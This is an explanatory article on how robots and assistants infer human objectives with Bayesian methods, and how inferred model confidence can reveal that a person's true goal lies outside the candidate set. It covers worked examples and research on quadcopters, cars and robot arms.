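# Detecting that a person's true objective lies outside an assistant's hypothesis space

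## How an assistant infers what a person wants, and why it may not notice that every candidate is wrong

Objective inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. A household robot must do this when someone pushes its arm aside, and a car's software must do it to predict which exit of a junction a pedestrian is heading for. The assistant, meaning any system that acts for or around a person, can observe the behaviour but not the objective behind it. Its designers therefore give it a set of candidate objectives, called the *hypothesis space* Θ, and the assistant compares how well each candidate θ explains the behaviour.

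Θ can be a short list of places in a building or a continuous range of weights on *features*, the measurable aspects of a task, such as a cup's distance from the table. Either way, someone fixes Θ beforehand, and the person may want something that no candidate adequately represents. The hypothesis space is then *misspecified*. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people. Her push also changes the arm's distance to the table, so the robot attributes the push to a preference about that distance and moves the arm closer to the table.

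The calculation in that example contains no error. The robot picked the best explanation it had, and the right one was missing.

### From behaviour to probabilities

The *likelihood* of a candidate, P(D | θ), is the probability that the candidate, together with a model of how people act, gives to the observed behaviour D. Before seeing any behaviour the assistant also holds a prior probability P(θ) for each candidate. Bayes' rule combines the two:

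P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(D | θ′) P(θ′)

The denominator sums over every candidate θ′ in Θ (or integrates, if Θ is continuous). The left side is the *posterior*, the probabilities the assistant assigns to the candidates after seeing the behaviour.

Cognitive scientists use the same rule to describe how people understand one another's actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models planning as going from a goal to actions, and the observer as working backwards from the actions to the goal. The corresponding field in machine learning is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function, a numerical score for what happens in a task, from the behaviour of someone who is presumably trying to score well. Early methods returned a single best reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) combined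 prior knowledge with the person's actions to produce a probability distribution over all possible reward functions.

None of this works without a model that turns an objective into expected actions. A model of perfect people would be useless, since one clumsy step would reduce the likelihood of the true objective to zero. Most researchers use the *Boltzmann model* instead, which treats people as noisy optimisers:

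P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a in situation s, judged by objective θ, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. The *inverse temperature* β sets how closely behaviour follows the objective. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. If two actions differ in value by 1, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely at β = 1 and about 20 times as likely at β = 3. As β grows without limit, the probability that the person errs approaches zero. To find the probability of a record of several actions, the assistant multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions.

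*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses the formula and credits it to Luce's work of 1959 and that of Ziebart and colleagues in 2010. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) equates it with the multinomial logit model and, for choices between two options, with the Bradley-Terry model. The survey also reports a justification for it. Suppose a person's choices are, on average, within some fixed slack of the best available. Of all the ways of choosing that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy, which means it assumes the least beyond that description. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the formula to many kinds of feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody could list them.

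This model is a crude description of people, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) counts it among the standard models that real human behaviour does not obey. Designers usually fix β in advance, but an assistant can instead infer it from behaviour and treat a low value as a sign that its model explains the person badly.

### The assumption that the answer is on the list

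Bayes' rule compares the members of Θ only with one another, and applying it assumes that one of them is right, or close enough. The same assumption is part of the problem definition in *goal recognition*, the branch of AI that infers which end state an agent is working towards from part of its actions. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) defines a goal recognition problem as the workings of the domain, the initial state, the observed actions and a set of possible goals that includes the correct one. It defines a solution as a non-empty subset of those goals, which rules out the answer "none of them".

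Newer methods still follow this convention. When Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested language models as goal recognisers, they kept the true goal in the set and instructed each model to give every candidate a score between 0 and 1, with the scores summing to 1. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, train a model to imitate behaviour for each candidate goal and choose the goal whose model best matches what they observe. They list the closed, known set of goals as the first limitation of their method and describe it as the standard formulation in much of the field. They write that recognising goals outside the set would need further tools such as novelty detection. Theoretical work on faulty inference also tends to leave out this fault. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*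 (2024) analyses wrong models of how people act, but assumes that the true reward function is in the set under consideration.

Researchers have decent reasons for assuming that the person's true objective is among the candidates. The assumption makes the problem well defined and lets them score their methods. It is also true in some settings, such as a warehouse where the only possible destinations are four loading bays, but it isn't guaranteed to hold in a home or an office.

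### Ten steps towards an unknown goal

Suppose a person in a large open space can step in four directions. One leads towards goal A and another towards goal B, and both goals are far enough away that these directions stay the same as the person walks. The assistant knows only these two goals and gives each a prior of one half. For a person heading to A, it assigns probability 0.70 to a step towards A and 0.10 to each of the other three directions. For a person heading to B, it assigns 0.85 to a step towards B and 0.05 to each of the others, so it expects people heading to B to walk straighter than people heading to A. Both are Boltzmann models in which a step towards the goal is worth 1 and any other step 0, with β about 1.95 for A and 2.83 for B.

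The person actually wants to reach C, which lies in the third direction and is not one of the goals the assistant considers. The person takes ten steps towards C, and each step changes the distance to A and the distance to B by the same amount.

Under A, the ten steps have likelihood 0.10¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Under B, the likelihood is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The first is 1,024 times the second, and since the priors are equal, the posterior on A is 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. But a model with no goals, in which the person picks each direction at random with probability 0.25, gives the same ten steps a probability of 0.25¹⁰, roughly 9,500 times the likelihood under A.

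| Steps towards C | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Posterior on A | Random steps explain the record better than A by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.667 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.889 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.970 | 98 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.999 | 9,537 |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 9.5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.999999 | 91 million |

Goal A scores highest because its model assigns a higher probability to stray steps and the record contains only stray steps, not because of where the person is going.

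If a person instead takes three steps towards A, the likelihoods are 0.70³ and 0.05³, and the posterior on A is 0.9996. The posteriors alone would hardly distinguish this record from the ten-step one, even though A makes the three steps about 22 times more likely than random walking does and the ten steps thousands of times less likely.

The information disappears in the denominator of Bayes' rule. That sum is the probability which the assistant's model as a whole gave to the record, here about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Dividing by it makes the posterior sum to one, and any factor that lowers all the likelihoods equally cancels out. The assistant has computed the one number that could have raised the alarm and then divided it away. (The number needs a yardstick, since every long record has a low probability. Random stepping served as one here.)

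An assistant can be unsure which of its candidate objectives is right, and the spread of the posterior measures that doubt. It can also be unsure whether any of them is right, which the posterior cannot represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) makes this criticism even of methods that keep a full probability distribution over objectives. Such methods treat human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them is.

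The same arithmetic applies to working recognisers. In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) simulated an agent in a ten-metre square that walks around an obstacle to one of two goals. In 200 episodes, they removed the true goal from the candidate set and left the other goal and two decoys placed off the agent's path. One of the methods they tested, the Online Waypoint Recognizer, runs a separate tracking filter for each candidate and weights the candidates by likelihood. It ended all 200 episodes with full confidence in a wrong goal. A rule of thumb based on distance and heading gave a wrong goal a confidence of at least 0.9 in 95% of episodes, and a particle filter, which represents its belief by many weighted samples, did so in 38%.

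Anschel and Keren's own method, WoRD, learns from recorded paths how agents move towards a given place, and it reached 0.9 confidence in only 3% of episodes. They describe this as degrading towards uncertainty, which is too favourable, because WoRD's average confidence in its top candidate was still 0.80. Spreading belief evenly over the three wrong goals would have given 0.33. A softer likelihood therefore reduces the error but doesn't remove it. These percentages come from a toy setting chosen for its simplicity, so they should not be applied to streets or kitchens. The tracking filter's failure doesn't depend on that setting, though, because it follows from sharp likelihoods and the requirement that probabilities sum to one.

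### Why more data does not help

One might hope that a longer record would expose the mistake. The table suggests otherwise, and statisticians have known the general result since the 1960s. It rests on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. Write p₀(a) for the true probability that the person takes action a, and p(a | θ) for the probability under candidate θ. The divergence is

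K(p₀, θ) = Σ p₀(a) log [ p₀(a) / p(a | θ) ]

with the sum over all actions. It is zero when the candidate predicts behaviour exactly and positive otherwise, and it grows quickly when the person often does things to which the candidate gives little probability.

The divergence governs the posterior through the ratio of the posterior on A to the posterior on B. Each new step multiplies this ratio by p(a | A) / p(a | B), so its logarithm is a running total with one term per step. If the steps are independent draws from p₀, the average term approaches K(p₀, B) − K(p₀, A). When A has the smaller divergence, this difference is positive, so the total grows without limit and the posterior on A goes to one.

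If the person always steps towards C, the divergence is log 10 (about 2.30) from A and log 20 (about 3.00) from B. The difference is log 2, so the odds on A double at every step. A still wins in the long run if the person is less consistent. If they step towards C with probability 0.70 and in each other direction with probability 0.10, the divergences are 1.17 for A and 1.77 for B. Random stepping has a divergence of 0.45, so it is closer to the truth than either candidate.

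Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of points that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution of the data. The set can contain more than one point, and the posterior need not converge to any one of them. In the walker example, suppose B has the same looser model as A, 0.70 and 0.10, so that the two are equally far from the truth. If the person mostly steps towards C but occasionally towards A or B, the posterior follows a random walk. For as long as the record continues, it will at times come close to certainty about A and at other times close to certainty about B. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point, again without assuming that the model is true.

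Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, later extended the result to much richer hypothesis spaces. They proved that the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, and they bounded how fast. Their theorem requires that the smallest divergence be finite, that the prior put enough probability close to the best candidate, and that the hypothesis space not be too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, construct examples in which prior probability near the best candidate, measured by the divergence, is not enough to make the posterior concentrate there. For a short list of goals with no zero probabilities, these problems mostly disappear. The independence assumption is harder to justify, because a person's next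 step usually depends on the last one. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, gives sufficient conditions for convergence when every hypothesis is wrong and the data have complex dependencies.

"Closest" here refers to the candidate whose *predicted behaviour* is closest to the person's behaviour. The posterior settles on that candidate, but the theorems don't guarantee that pursuing it would suit the person best. For example, if A is a pharmacy and C is a bus stop, an assistant that took the wheelchair ramp to the pharmacy would not help someone waiting for a bus.

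More steps of the same kind therefore make the assistant surer of A without bringing A any closer to the truth. The longer record also contains more evidence that something is wrong, as the last column of the table shows, but an assistant can use that evidence only if it compares its candidates with something outside Θ. More varied behaviour can also help. Bobu and colleagues observe that a person may want something outside Θ while each single input still looks like a slightly noisy version of something inside it, and that it becomes clear only over many inputs that no one candidate explains them all.

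Starting with a larger Θ may not solve the problem. Bobu and colleagues argue that even a complex space isn't guaranteed to cover everything a person might want, and that rebuilding the space whenever new data arrive risks fitting it to the latest few observations. Extra candidates can also reduce accuracy. When Anschel and Keren kept both true goals and added six irrelevant ones, WoRD's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%.

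### Ambiguity is a different problem

An assistant can also be unsure when the right objective is in Θ, because the observations so far do not single it out. This problem is *ambiguity*. Pereira and colleagues describe an agent that stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. An observer who sees all six moves of one plan can tell that the word is RED. If the last move, which puts R on top of E, is hidden, the answer is no longer obvious. If the agent had been spelling BAD, the right objective would have been *absent* from Θ, and a recogniser limited to Θ would have kept comparing SAD with BED until the last move.

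Further observation usually resolves ambiguity if the recogniser uses it. In tests by Gusmão and colleagues, a conventional method that counts the unavoidable steps towards each goal had the true goal among its top-ranked answers in 45% of problems when given a tenth of the actions, and in 99% when given all of them. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the tests, rose from 47% to 79%. The older GPT-4o started at 44%, fell to 32% when given three tenths of the actions, and recovered only to 45% when given all of them. Its failure to integrate the evidence had nothing to do with a missing goal.

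Premature certainty does not show that a goal is missing either, because an assistant can be confident in a wrong goal even when the right one is among its candidates. Cars on a roundabout follow the same arc until they leave it, so several exits remain possible for much of the way. Anschel and Keren trained a neural network to predict a car's exit from part of its path. At 48% of the moments they tested, the network gave a wrong exit a probability of at least 0.92, although the right exit was always among its options. Another method, WoRD, did so at 14%.

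An undecided posterior doesn't show that the answer is on the list either. Suppose A and B again share the looser model but now lie in the same direction, so that a step that way has probability 0.70 under both models. The posterior is still one half each after ten such steps, when the person really is heading for one of the two, and after ten steps towards C, when the person is heading for neither. The likelihoods distinguish the two cases. Under either model, the ten steps towards A and B have a likelihood of about 0.028, some 30,000 times their likelihood under random stepping, while the ten steps towards C have a likelihood of one in ten billion.

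## Inferring confidence in a prediction of where a person will go

In the ten-step example, random stepping explained the walk better than either goal did, which was a sign of trouble. An assistant can make this comparison part of its inference by treating β as unknown. The Boltzmann model with β = 0 is random stepping, so the assistant tests the candidate goals against random behaviour every time it applies Bayes' rule.

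Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this idea to steer a small quadcopter across a room where a person is walking. The quadcopter does not assist the person and only needs to stay out of the way, so it must predict where the person will be over the next few seconds. The person may be heading for a place missing from its list of possible destinations, or stepping around an obstacle missing from its map.

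Researchers usually call β the *rationality coefficient* and take a low value to mean that the person is less rational. Fisac and colleagues take it to mean that the model fits the person poorly, since someone whose movements look random may have a good reason that the model leaves out. They call the inferred value *model confidence*. It is also called *situational confidence*, because it describes how well the model explains this person at this moment.

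### How the robot updates its confidence

The quadcopter's model scores each step a person could take by the length of the route that would result, which is the step itself plus the straight line from there to the goal:

Q(x, u; g) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖

Here x is the person's position, u the step and g the goal. If the goal is far away, stepping one metre sideways instead of straight towards it makes the route about a metre longer. The direct step is then 5% more likely than the sideways one at β = 0.05, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 10.

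At each moment the robot works out the person's latest action from how far they have moved, then updates its belief over β by Bayes' rule, using likelihoods from the Boltzmann model. β can be any number from zero upwards, but the update has to finish before the person's next movement, so the robot considers only a few values. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten, spaced on a logarithmic scale, were enough. The lowest value limits how unsure the robot can become, so it should be close to zero.

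A model can fit a person well for a minute and then fail, so the robot also gives old evidence less weight over time. Before each update, it moves its belief over β slightly back towards an even spread. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) do this by replacing the current belief with (1 − ε) times that belief plus ε times the robot's initial belief, where ε is a small number. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, by Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, uses a similar rule.

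The robot usually doesn't know the goal either, so it can keep a joint belief over β and θ, where θ is one of the known destinations, and update it with each step. This becomes too slow when θ has many possible values, so Fisac and colleagues suggest keeping a running estimate of θ and using Bayesian inference only for β. The quadcopter treats the person's walking speed this way. The robot can also use a fall in β to decide when it is most worth estimating θ again.

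For each pair, the robot calculates how likely the person is to be at each point of a grid at each future moment. It then averages these results into a single prediction, weighting each pair by its probability. The prediction is a narrow band leading to a goal when high values of β are the most probable, and spreads out in all directions when low values are. The planner rejects any point on a flight path where the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 1%, so a wider prediction normally makes the robot keep further from the person. β affects the robot's behaviour only through the width of the prediction, and there is no separate alarm for low confidence.

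### The ten steps again

The example of the walker from the first section shows the effect of inferring β as well as the goal. Let β = 1 stand for the step probabilities given there for A and B, and β = 0 for random stepping. The assistant initially gives each of the four pairs of β and goal a probability of one quarter. The person again walks towards C.

| Steps towards C | Probability of β = 0 | Posterior on A with β inferred | Posterior on A with β fixed at 1 |
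|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.538 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.965 | 0.514 | 0.889 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.502 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.50003 | 0.999 |

After ten steps, the assistant is almost certain that β = 0, and its belief over A and B has returned to nearly even, because random steps are equally probable whichever goal the person has. It now gives the next step a probability of 0.25 in every direction, whereas with β fixed it would give 0.70 towards A and only 0.10 towards C. The inferred-β forecast is still poor for someone walking steadily towards C, but a robot that plans with it will leave some room on that side.

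Inferring β instead of fixing it lowers confidence only slightly when the model is right. After three steps towards A, the probability of β = 1 is 0.92 and the posterior on A is 0.96, compared with 0.9996 when β is fixed.

The same example shows why the assistant has to discount old evidence. Suppose the person takes ten steps towards C, then turns and walks to A. Without discounting, it takes ten steps towards A before β = 1 is again more likely than not. After a hundred steps towards C, it would take ninety. If the assistant mixes 5% of its starting belief back in before each update, four steps are enough, however long the detour was. The drawback is that the probability of β = 0 never rises above about 0.99.

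When motion is continuous, a robot can take several seconds to regain confidence in a model of a person. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) considered a robot with two models of a pedestrian. In the first, the pedestrian walks roughly straight, and in the second, they move in random directions. The robot starts with a probability of only 0.1 on the first model. They calculated that, if the first model were true, the robot would need 3.2 seconds to reach 0.9 for someone who walks exactly straight, and up to 11.2 seconds for someone who keeps veering by about 15 degrees, which is still fairly likely under that model.

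Some missing goals don't lower β. If C lies just behind A, every step towards C is also a step towards A, so the assistant's confidence in A stays high. This hardly matters if a robot only has to avoid a collision in the next two seconds, because the person is in fact moving that way, but it would matter if the robot had to open the right door.

A goal missing from the predictor's hypotheses can be dangerous when it lies between two known ones. Bansal and colleagues tested this case with a predictor that inferred the goal but had a fixed noise level. The person walked straight down the middle, the predictor put too little probability on that path, and the robot collided with the person. The test doesn't show whether inferring β would have prevented the collision. Their remedy was to use the model only to rule out unlikely actions and to treat the rest as equally possible. Walking straight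 ahead was likely enough to remain, so the robot kept clear of the person.

### Forty-eight recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues tested their method on 48 recorded walks, in which 16 people each walked through three set-ups. They replayed each recording while a simulated quadcopter flew to its own destination, and measured the quadcopter's travel time and closest distance to the person. They compared the inferred β with two fixed values, 0.05 for very low confidence in the robot's model and 10 for high confidence.

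In the first set-up, people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew, and all three versions performed about equally well. The low-confidence version wasn't slower, although Fisac and colleagues had expected it to be.

In the second, people walked to the same goal but had to go round a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. Compared with either fixed value, the inferred β kept the quadcopter further from the person and got it to its destination sooner.

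The third set-up directly tested the effect of a missing goal. People walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals. All three versions kept a similar distance from the person. With β inferred, the robot was several seconds faster than with either fixed value.

Fisac and colleagues conclude that inferring β makes flights safer and more efficient when the model is missing an obstacle or a goal. Their measurements show a safety gain only for the missing obstacle, while for the missing goal, inferring β saved time. The two baselines fix β at the extremes of a range, so a well-chosen fixed value in between might have performed closer to the inferred β. The tests also used recordings of people, who could not react to the drone.

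Surprisingly, in the coffee-spill test, the low-confidence version came closer to people than the version with inferred β. This may be partly because a wide prediction spreads the same total probability over more floor. The test area was 3.66 metres square, and the collision zone around a person was a square 30 centimetres wide. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of finding them in a given zone of that size would be about 0.7%, which is under the planner's 1% limit. The planner enlarges the zone to allow for flight errors, which raises the figure. In a hall ten metres square, the zone would have to be a metre wide to reach 1%. With a smaller zone and a uniform prediction, the planner would allow the robot to fly anywhere in the hall. A low β therefore produces caution only if the limit is low enough for the size of the space.

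### What the safety certificate covers

Fisac and colleagues also offer what they call a probabilistic safety certificate, which combines a worst-case analysis of the robot with a probabilistic prediction of the person.

The analysis of the robot comes from FaSTrack, an earlier planning method. A real quadcopter drifts from its planned path because of momentum and wind. Before the flight, FaSTrack computes how far the quadcopter can drift in the worst case and a controller that keeps it within that distance. This distance defines a box around each planned position. The quadcopter stays inside the box as long as the disturbances stay within the assumed limits and the model of its flight is accurate.

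The planner then finds all the positions where the person would collide with any part of the box. At any single moment, the chance of a collision is no greater than the predicted probability that the person is in one of those positions. This bound follows from the definitions, but any error in the prediction carries over to it. If someone changes direction and β has not yet fallen, a predicted collision probability of 1% may be far too low.

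A robot needs to know the chance that it will collide with the person at least once along its path. Computing this exactly is too slow because the planner would have to consider every route the person might take, so Fisac and colleagues use the highest probability at any single moment instead. This is never higher than the probability for the whole path, and it may be much lower. Suppose a path has ten moments, each with a 1% chance of collision. The planner treats the chance for the whole path as 1%. That is correct if the same few routes cause the collision at every moment, but the true figure is 9.6% if the ten collisions are independent and 10% if no two can happen on the same route.

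Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic. They argue that people move continuously, so collisions at neighbouring moments tend to occur together, and assuming independence would make the robot too cautious. They add that the robot keeps replanning and can leave a path as the estimated risk grows. Both points are reasonable, but replanning only helps if there is still time to turn, and it doesn't produce a new figure for the risk. In their introduction, they promise paths that are collision-free with arbitrarily high probability, but their planner only keeps the predicted risk at each separate moment below a chosen limit.

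### More people, cars and learned predictors

Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, extended the method to several robots and several people, keeping the single-moment rule for each path. Predicting how everyone influences everyone else takes too much computation, so they predicted each person's movements separately and relied on β to compensate for the missing interactions. In a laboratory test with two quadcopters, the predictions widened when two people had to walk round each other to reach their goals, and the quadcopters gave them more room. They ran no comparison with β fixed, so the test illustrates the mechanism but does not measure its benefit.

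Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, did make such a comparison, for simulated cars. They worked on *safety monitors*, which leave the driving to an ordinary planner and take over when a collision is about to become unavoidable. Monitors usually allow for any action by the other driver, even steering straight into the robot, so they take over far too often. Their monitor guards only against manoeuvres that are plausible under a model of the driver.

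The model is a game in which one driver leads and the other makes room. The robot keeps a joint belief over the human driver's role and β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. If neither role explains the driving, the robot's estimate of β falls, so almost every manoeuvre becomes plausible and the monitor returns to guarding against the worst case.

The table gives their results for merging into a roundabout. The "modelled" driver plays the game rationally, while the "distracted" driver holds the same controls whatever happens. An override is a time step in which the monitor has control. The figures are averages per run.

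| Monitor | Overrides, modelled driver | Overrides, distracted driver | Collisions, distracted driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 23.3 | 42.1 | 0 |
| Game and inferred β | 4.7 | 41.7 | 0 |
| Game without β | not tested | 11.3 | 25% |
| Inferred β without game | 24.7 | not tested | not tested |

Without β, the monitor relied on its driver model even though the driver was not behaving as the model predicted. It took over too rarely, and the car crashed in a quarter of the runs. With β but without the game, the robot predicted drivers' behaviour as if they ignored it. It never collided with the modelled driver, but its confidence stayed low and it took over about as often as the worst-case monitor. Inferring confidence can therefore protect a robot from a poor model, but the robot still needs a good one to drive efficiently.

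Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real cars. Their monitor was less restrictive than the worst-case one, but the human drivers sometimes crossed its limits.

The methods so far need a list of goals or a formula for what people value. Nakamura and Bansal applied confidence inference to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts a driver's steering and acceleration directly, as a mean and a spread. They divide the predicted variance by β, which runs from 1 at full confidence down to 0.03, where the spread is nearly six times as wide. They then use the adjusted prediction to compute every position the driver's car could reach in the next three seconds.

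Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two scenes from a driving dataset, which they chose because the manoeuvres are rare in the data and the network was likely to predict them wrongly. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the far lane while the robot car approaches at 21 metres per second. With β, the robot car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked in time. Without β, it detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed, because it needed at least 22 metres to stop. In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign, and the robot car detected the danger at 48 metres with β and 6 metres without it. However, they tuned the lowest β by hand to work in these two scenes. The results show that the method can help, but not how often it would help or cause needless braking in ordinary traffic.

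*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies the approach to motorways and tests it on recorded traffic and on simulated cars cutting in. Bobu and colleagues applied the inference of β to a robot that uses demonstrations and physical corrections to learn the objective it has to carry out.

### Faster predictions

Slow computation has limited the method from the start, because each prediction covers every combination of β, goal, action and position. A robot that waits for the prediction has to move slowly. A project page on the original work, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence Based Human Predictions*, lists prediction from random samples as a next step.

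*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, March 2026) describes a program that simulates 8,192 copies of the person. It gives each copy a β and a goal, drawn at random from the current joint belief, and moves the copy forward one random action at a time. The copies' final positions form the prediction. No copy depends on another, so a graphics processor can move them all at once.

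With five values of β and ten goals, a ten-step prediction for one person took 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The 300-fold speed-up that Lu and colleagues report is relative to uncompiled code on an ordinary processor. Compiled code on that ordinary processor took 229 milliseconds, so the graphics processor accounts for a factor of about 29.

Lu and colleagues then sent a wheeled robot around a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres with up to five people in it. With five people and 21 possible goals, the program made 11 predictions a second, and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions covered most of the free floor. They fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone standing still, which helps the robot get through but leaves it less prepared for someone who suddenly sets off.

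The robot had some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. They also saw people change course because of the robot, an effect their model leaves out. They report no collision rates, no comparison with a fixed β and no trial with a goal deliberately left off the list. The tests show that the method is fast enough for a small group of people, but not how much the inferred confidence contributed to their safety.

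## Inferring confidence when learning from demonstrations and physical corrections

The quadcopter in the previous section used β only to predict where someone would walk. A robot arm that people teach by hand, however, acts on the objective it infers. If it wrongly concludes that someone wants cups carried close to the table, it will carry them that way from then on.

In 2018, Bobu and colleagues applied inferred confidence to this problem for corrections, in which a person pushes a robot arm while it is working. In 2020, they extended the method to demonstrations, in which the person guides the arm through the whole task. The person and the robot move the same arm, as in shared autonomy, where a robot combines a person's commands with its own actions.

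### One belief over weights and confidence

The arm scores each trajectory, meaning a complete path from start to finish, with a cost. Low costs are good:

C(x; θ) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + θ₃Φ₃(x)

Each Φ is a feature added up along the trajectory x, such as the cup's total distance from the table, and each θ is the weight on that feature. A candidate objective is therefore a list of weights. The Boltzmann model makes cheap trajectories more probable than expensive ones:

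P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β C(x; θ)) / Σ exp(−β C(x′; θ))

The sum runs over all the trajectories x′ the person could have chosen. As in the previous section, the robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β) and updates it by Bayes' rule, here after each demonstration.

To detect a missing feature, the robot finds the most probable β for each θ separately. It raises a flag if that β is below a threshold ε for every θ:

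for all θ in Θ: argmax over β of b(β | θ) < ε

A single θ with a high β prevents the flag, so the test depends on the candidate that best explains the person's input. Once the flag is raised, the robot can stop and ask, or ignore the input. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) uses a threshold of this kind to decide when the person should teach the arm a new feature.

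The joint belief also offers some protection without a flag. When only β = 0 explains a person's behaviour, the belief over θ does not change, as in the ten-step walk with β inferred. A robot that plans with the average over this belief therefore carries on much as before.

### Why the weights need a fixed length

In the Boltzmann formula, β and θ appear only as a product, so the weights (0, 1, 0) with β = 10 predict the same behaviour as the weights (0, 10, 0) with β = 1. If the robot allowed both, it could describe the same prediction as confident or unconfident, and comparing β between candidates would be meaningless.

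Bobu and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring every θ to have length one, so that the squares of its weights sum to one. The weights then represent only the relative importance of the features, and β alone represents how closely the person follows that weighting.

The absolute size of β still has no universal meaning. If a designer multiplied every feature by 100, the inferred β would be 100 times smaller. A threshold that works for one arm and task may be useless for another, and Bobu and colleagues recommend choosing it with a few simulated trajectories.

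### Learning from whole demonstrations

The sum in the Boltzmann formula covers every path the arm could take, which is too many to list, so Bobu and colleagues sum over 1,500 sampled trajectories instead. To make the sample, they drew random weight vectors of length one and used TrajOpt, an existing trajectory optimiser, to find a low-cost path for each.

They also replace the continuous ranges of θ and β with short lists. Each of three weights can be 0, 0.5 or 1 before scaling to length one, which leaves 19 different weightings. β can take nine values between 0.01 and 100, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The robot starts with equal probability on all 171 pairs and then works through the demonstrations:

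1. It adds up each feature along the demonstration.
2. For each pair of θ and β, it divides exp(−β × cost of the demonstration) by the sum of the same expression over the 1,500 sampled trajectories.
3. It multiplies its belief in each pair by the result and rescales.

For a fixed θ, the lowest β fits best if the demonstration costs at least as much as the average sampled trajectory. This is because the slope of the log-likelihood at β = 0 equals the average cost of the sampled trajectories minus the cost of the demonstration, and the slope only falls as β grows.

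Suppose there are only three sampled trajectories, with costs of 1, 2 and 3. If the person demonstrates the lowest-cost one, its probability is 0.33 at β = 0, 0.67 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3, so the demonstration favours a high β. If the person demonstrates the middle one, its probabilities at the same values of β are 0.33, 0.24 and 0.05, so the demonstration favours β = 0. The method raises a flag when a demonstration is little better than average under every candidate objective.

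The choice of sample therefore matters a great deal. TrajOpt produced each of the 1,500 trajectories to suit some mix of the known features, so their average cost is a fairly demanding standard. If the sample were full of erratic trajectories, its average cost would be high, and almost any sensible demonstration would look well explained. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for their sampling method but say it works well in practice.

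### Avoiding a laptop and avoiding a body

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed JACO arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The arm's motors cancelled its weight, and each person practised first. The researchers later ran the inference on the recordings, using three known features: efficiency (the sum of squared speeds), distance from the table, and a penalty for coming within a set radius of the laptop.

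In one test, participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop, and the robot had a feature for this. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weighting, which put all the weight on the laptop feature. For a good demonstration, β peaked at about 100, the highest value on the list.

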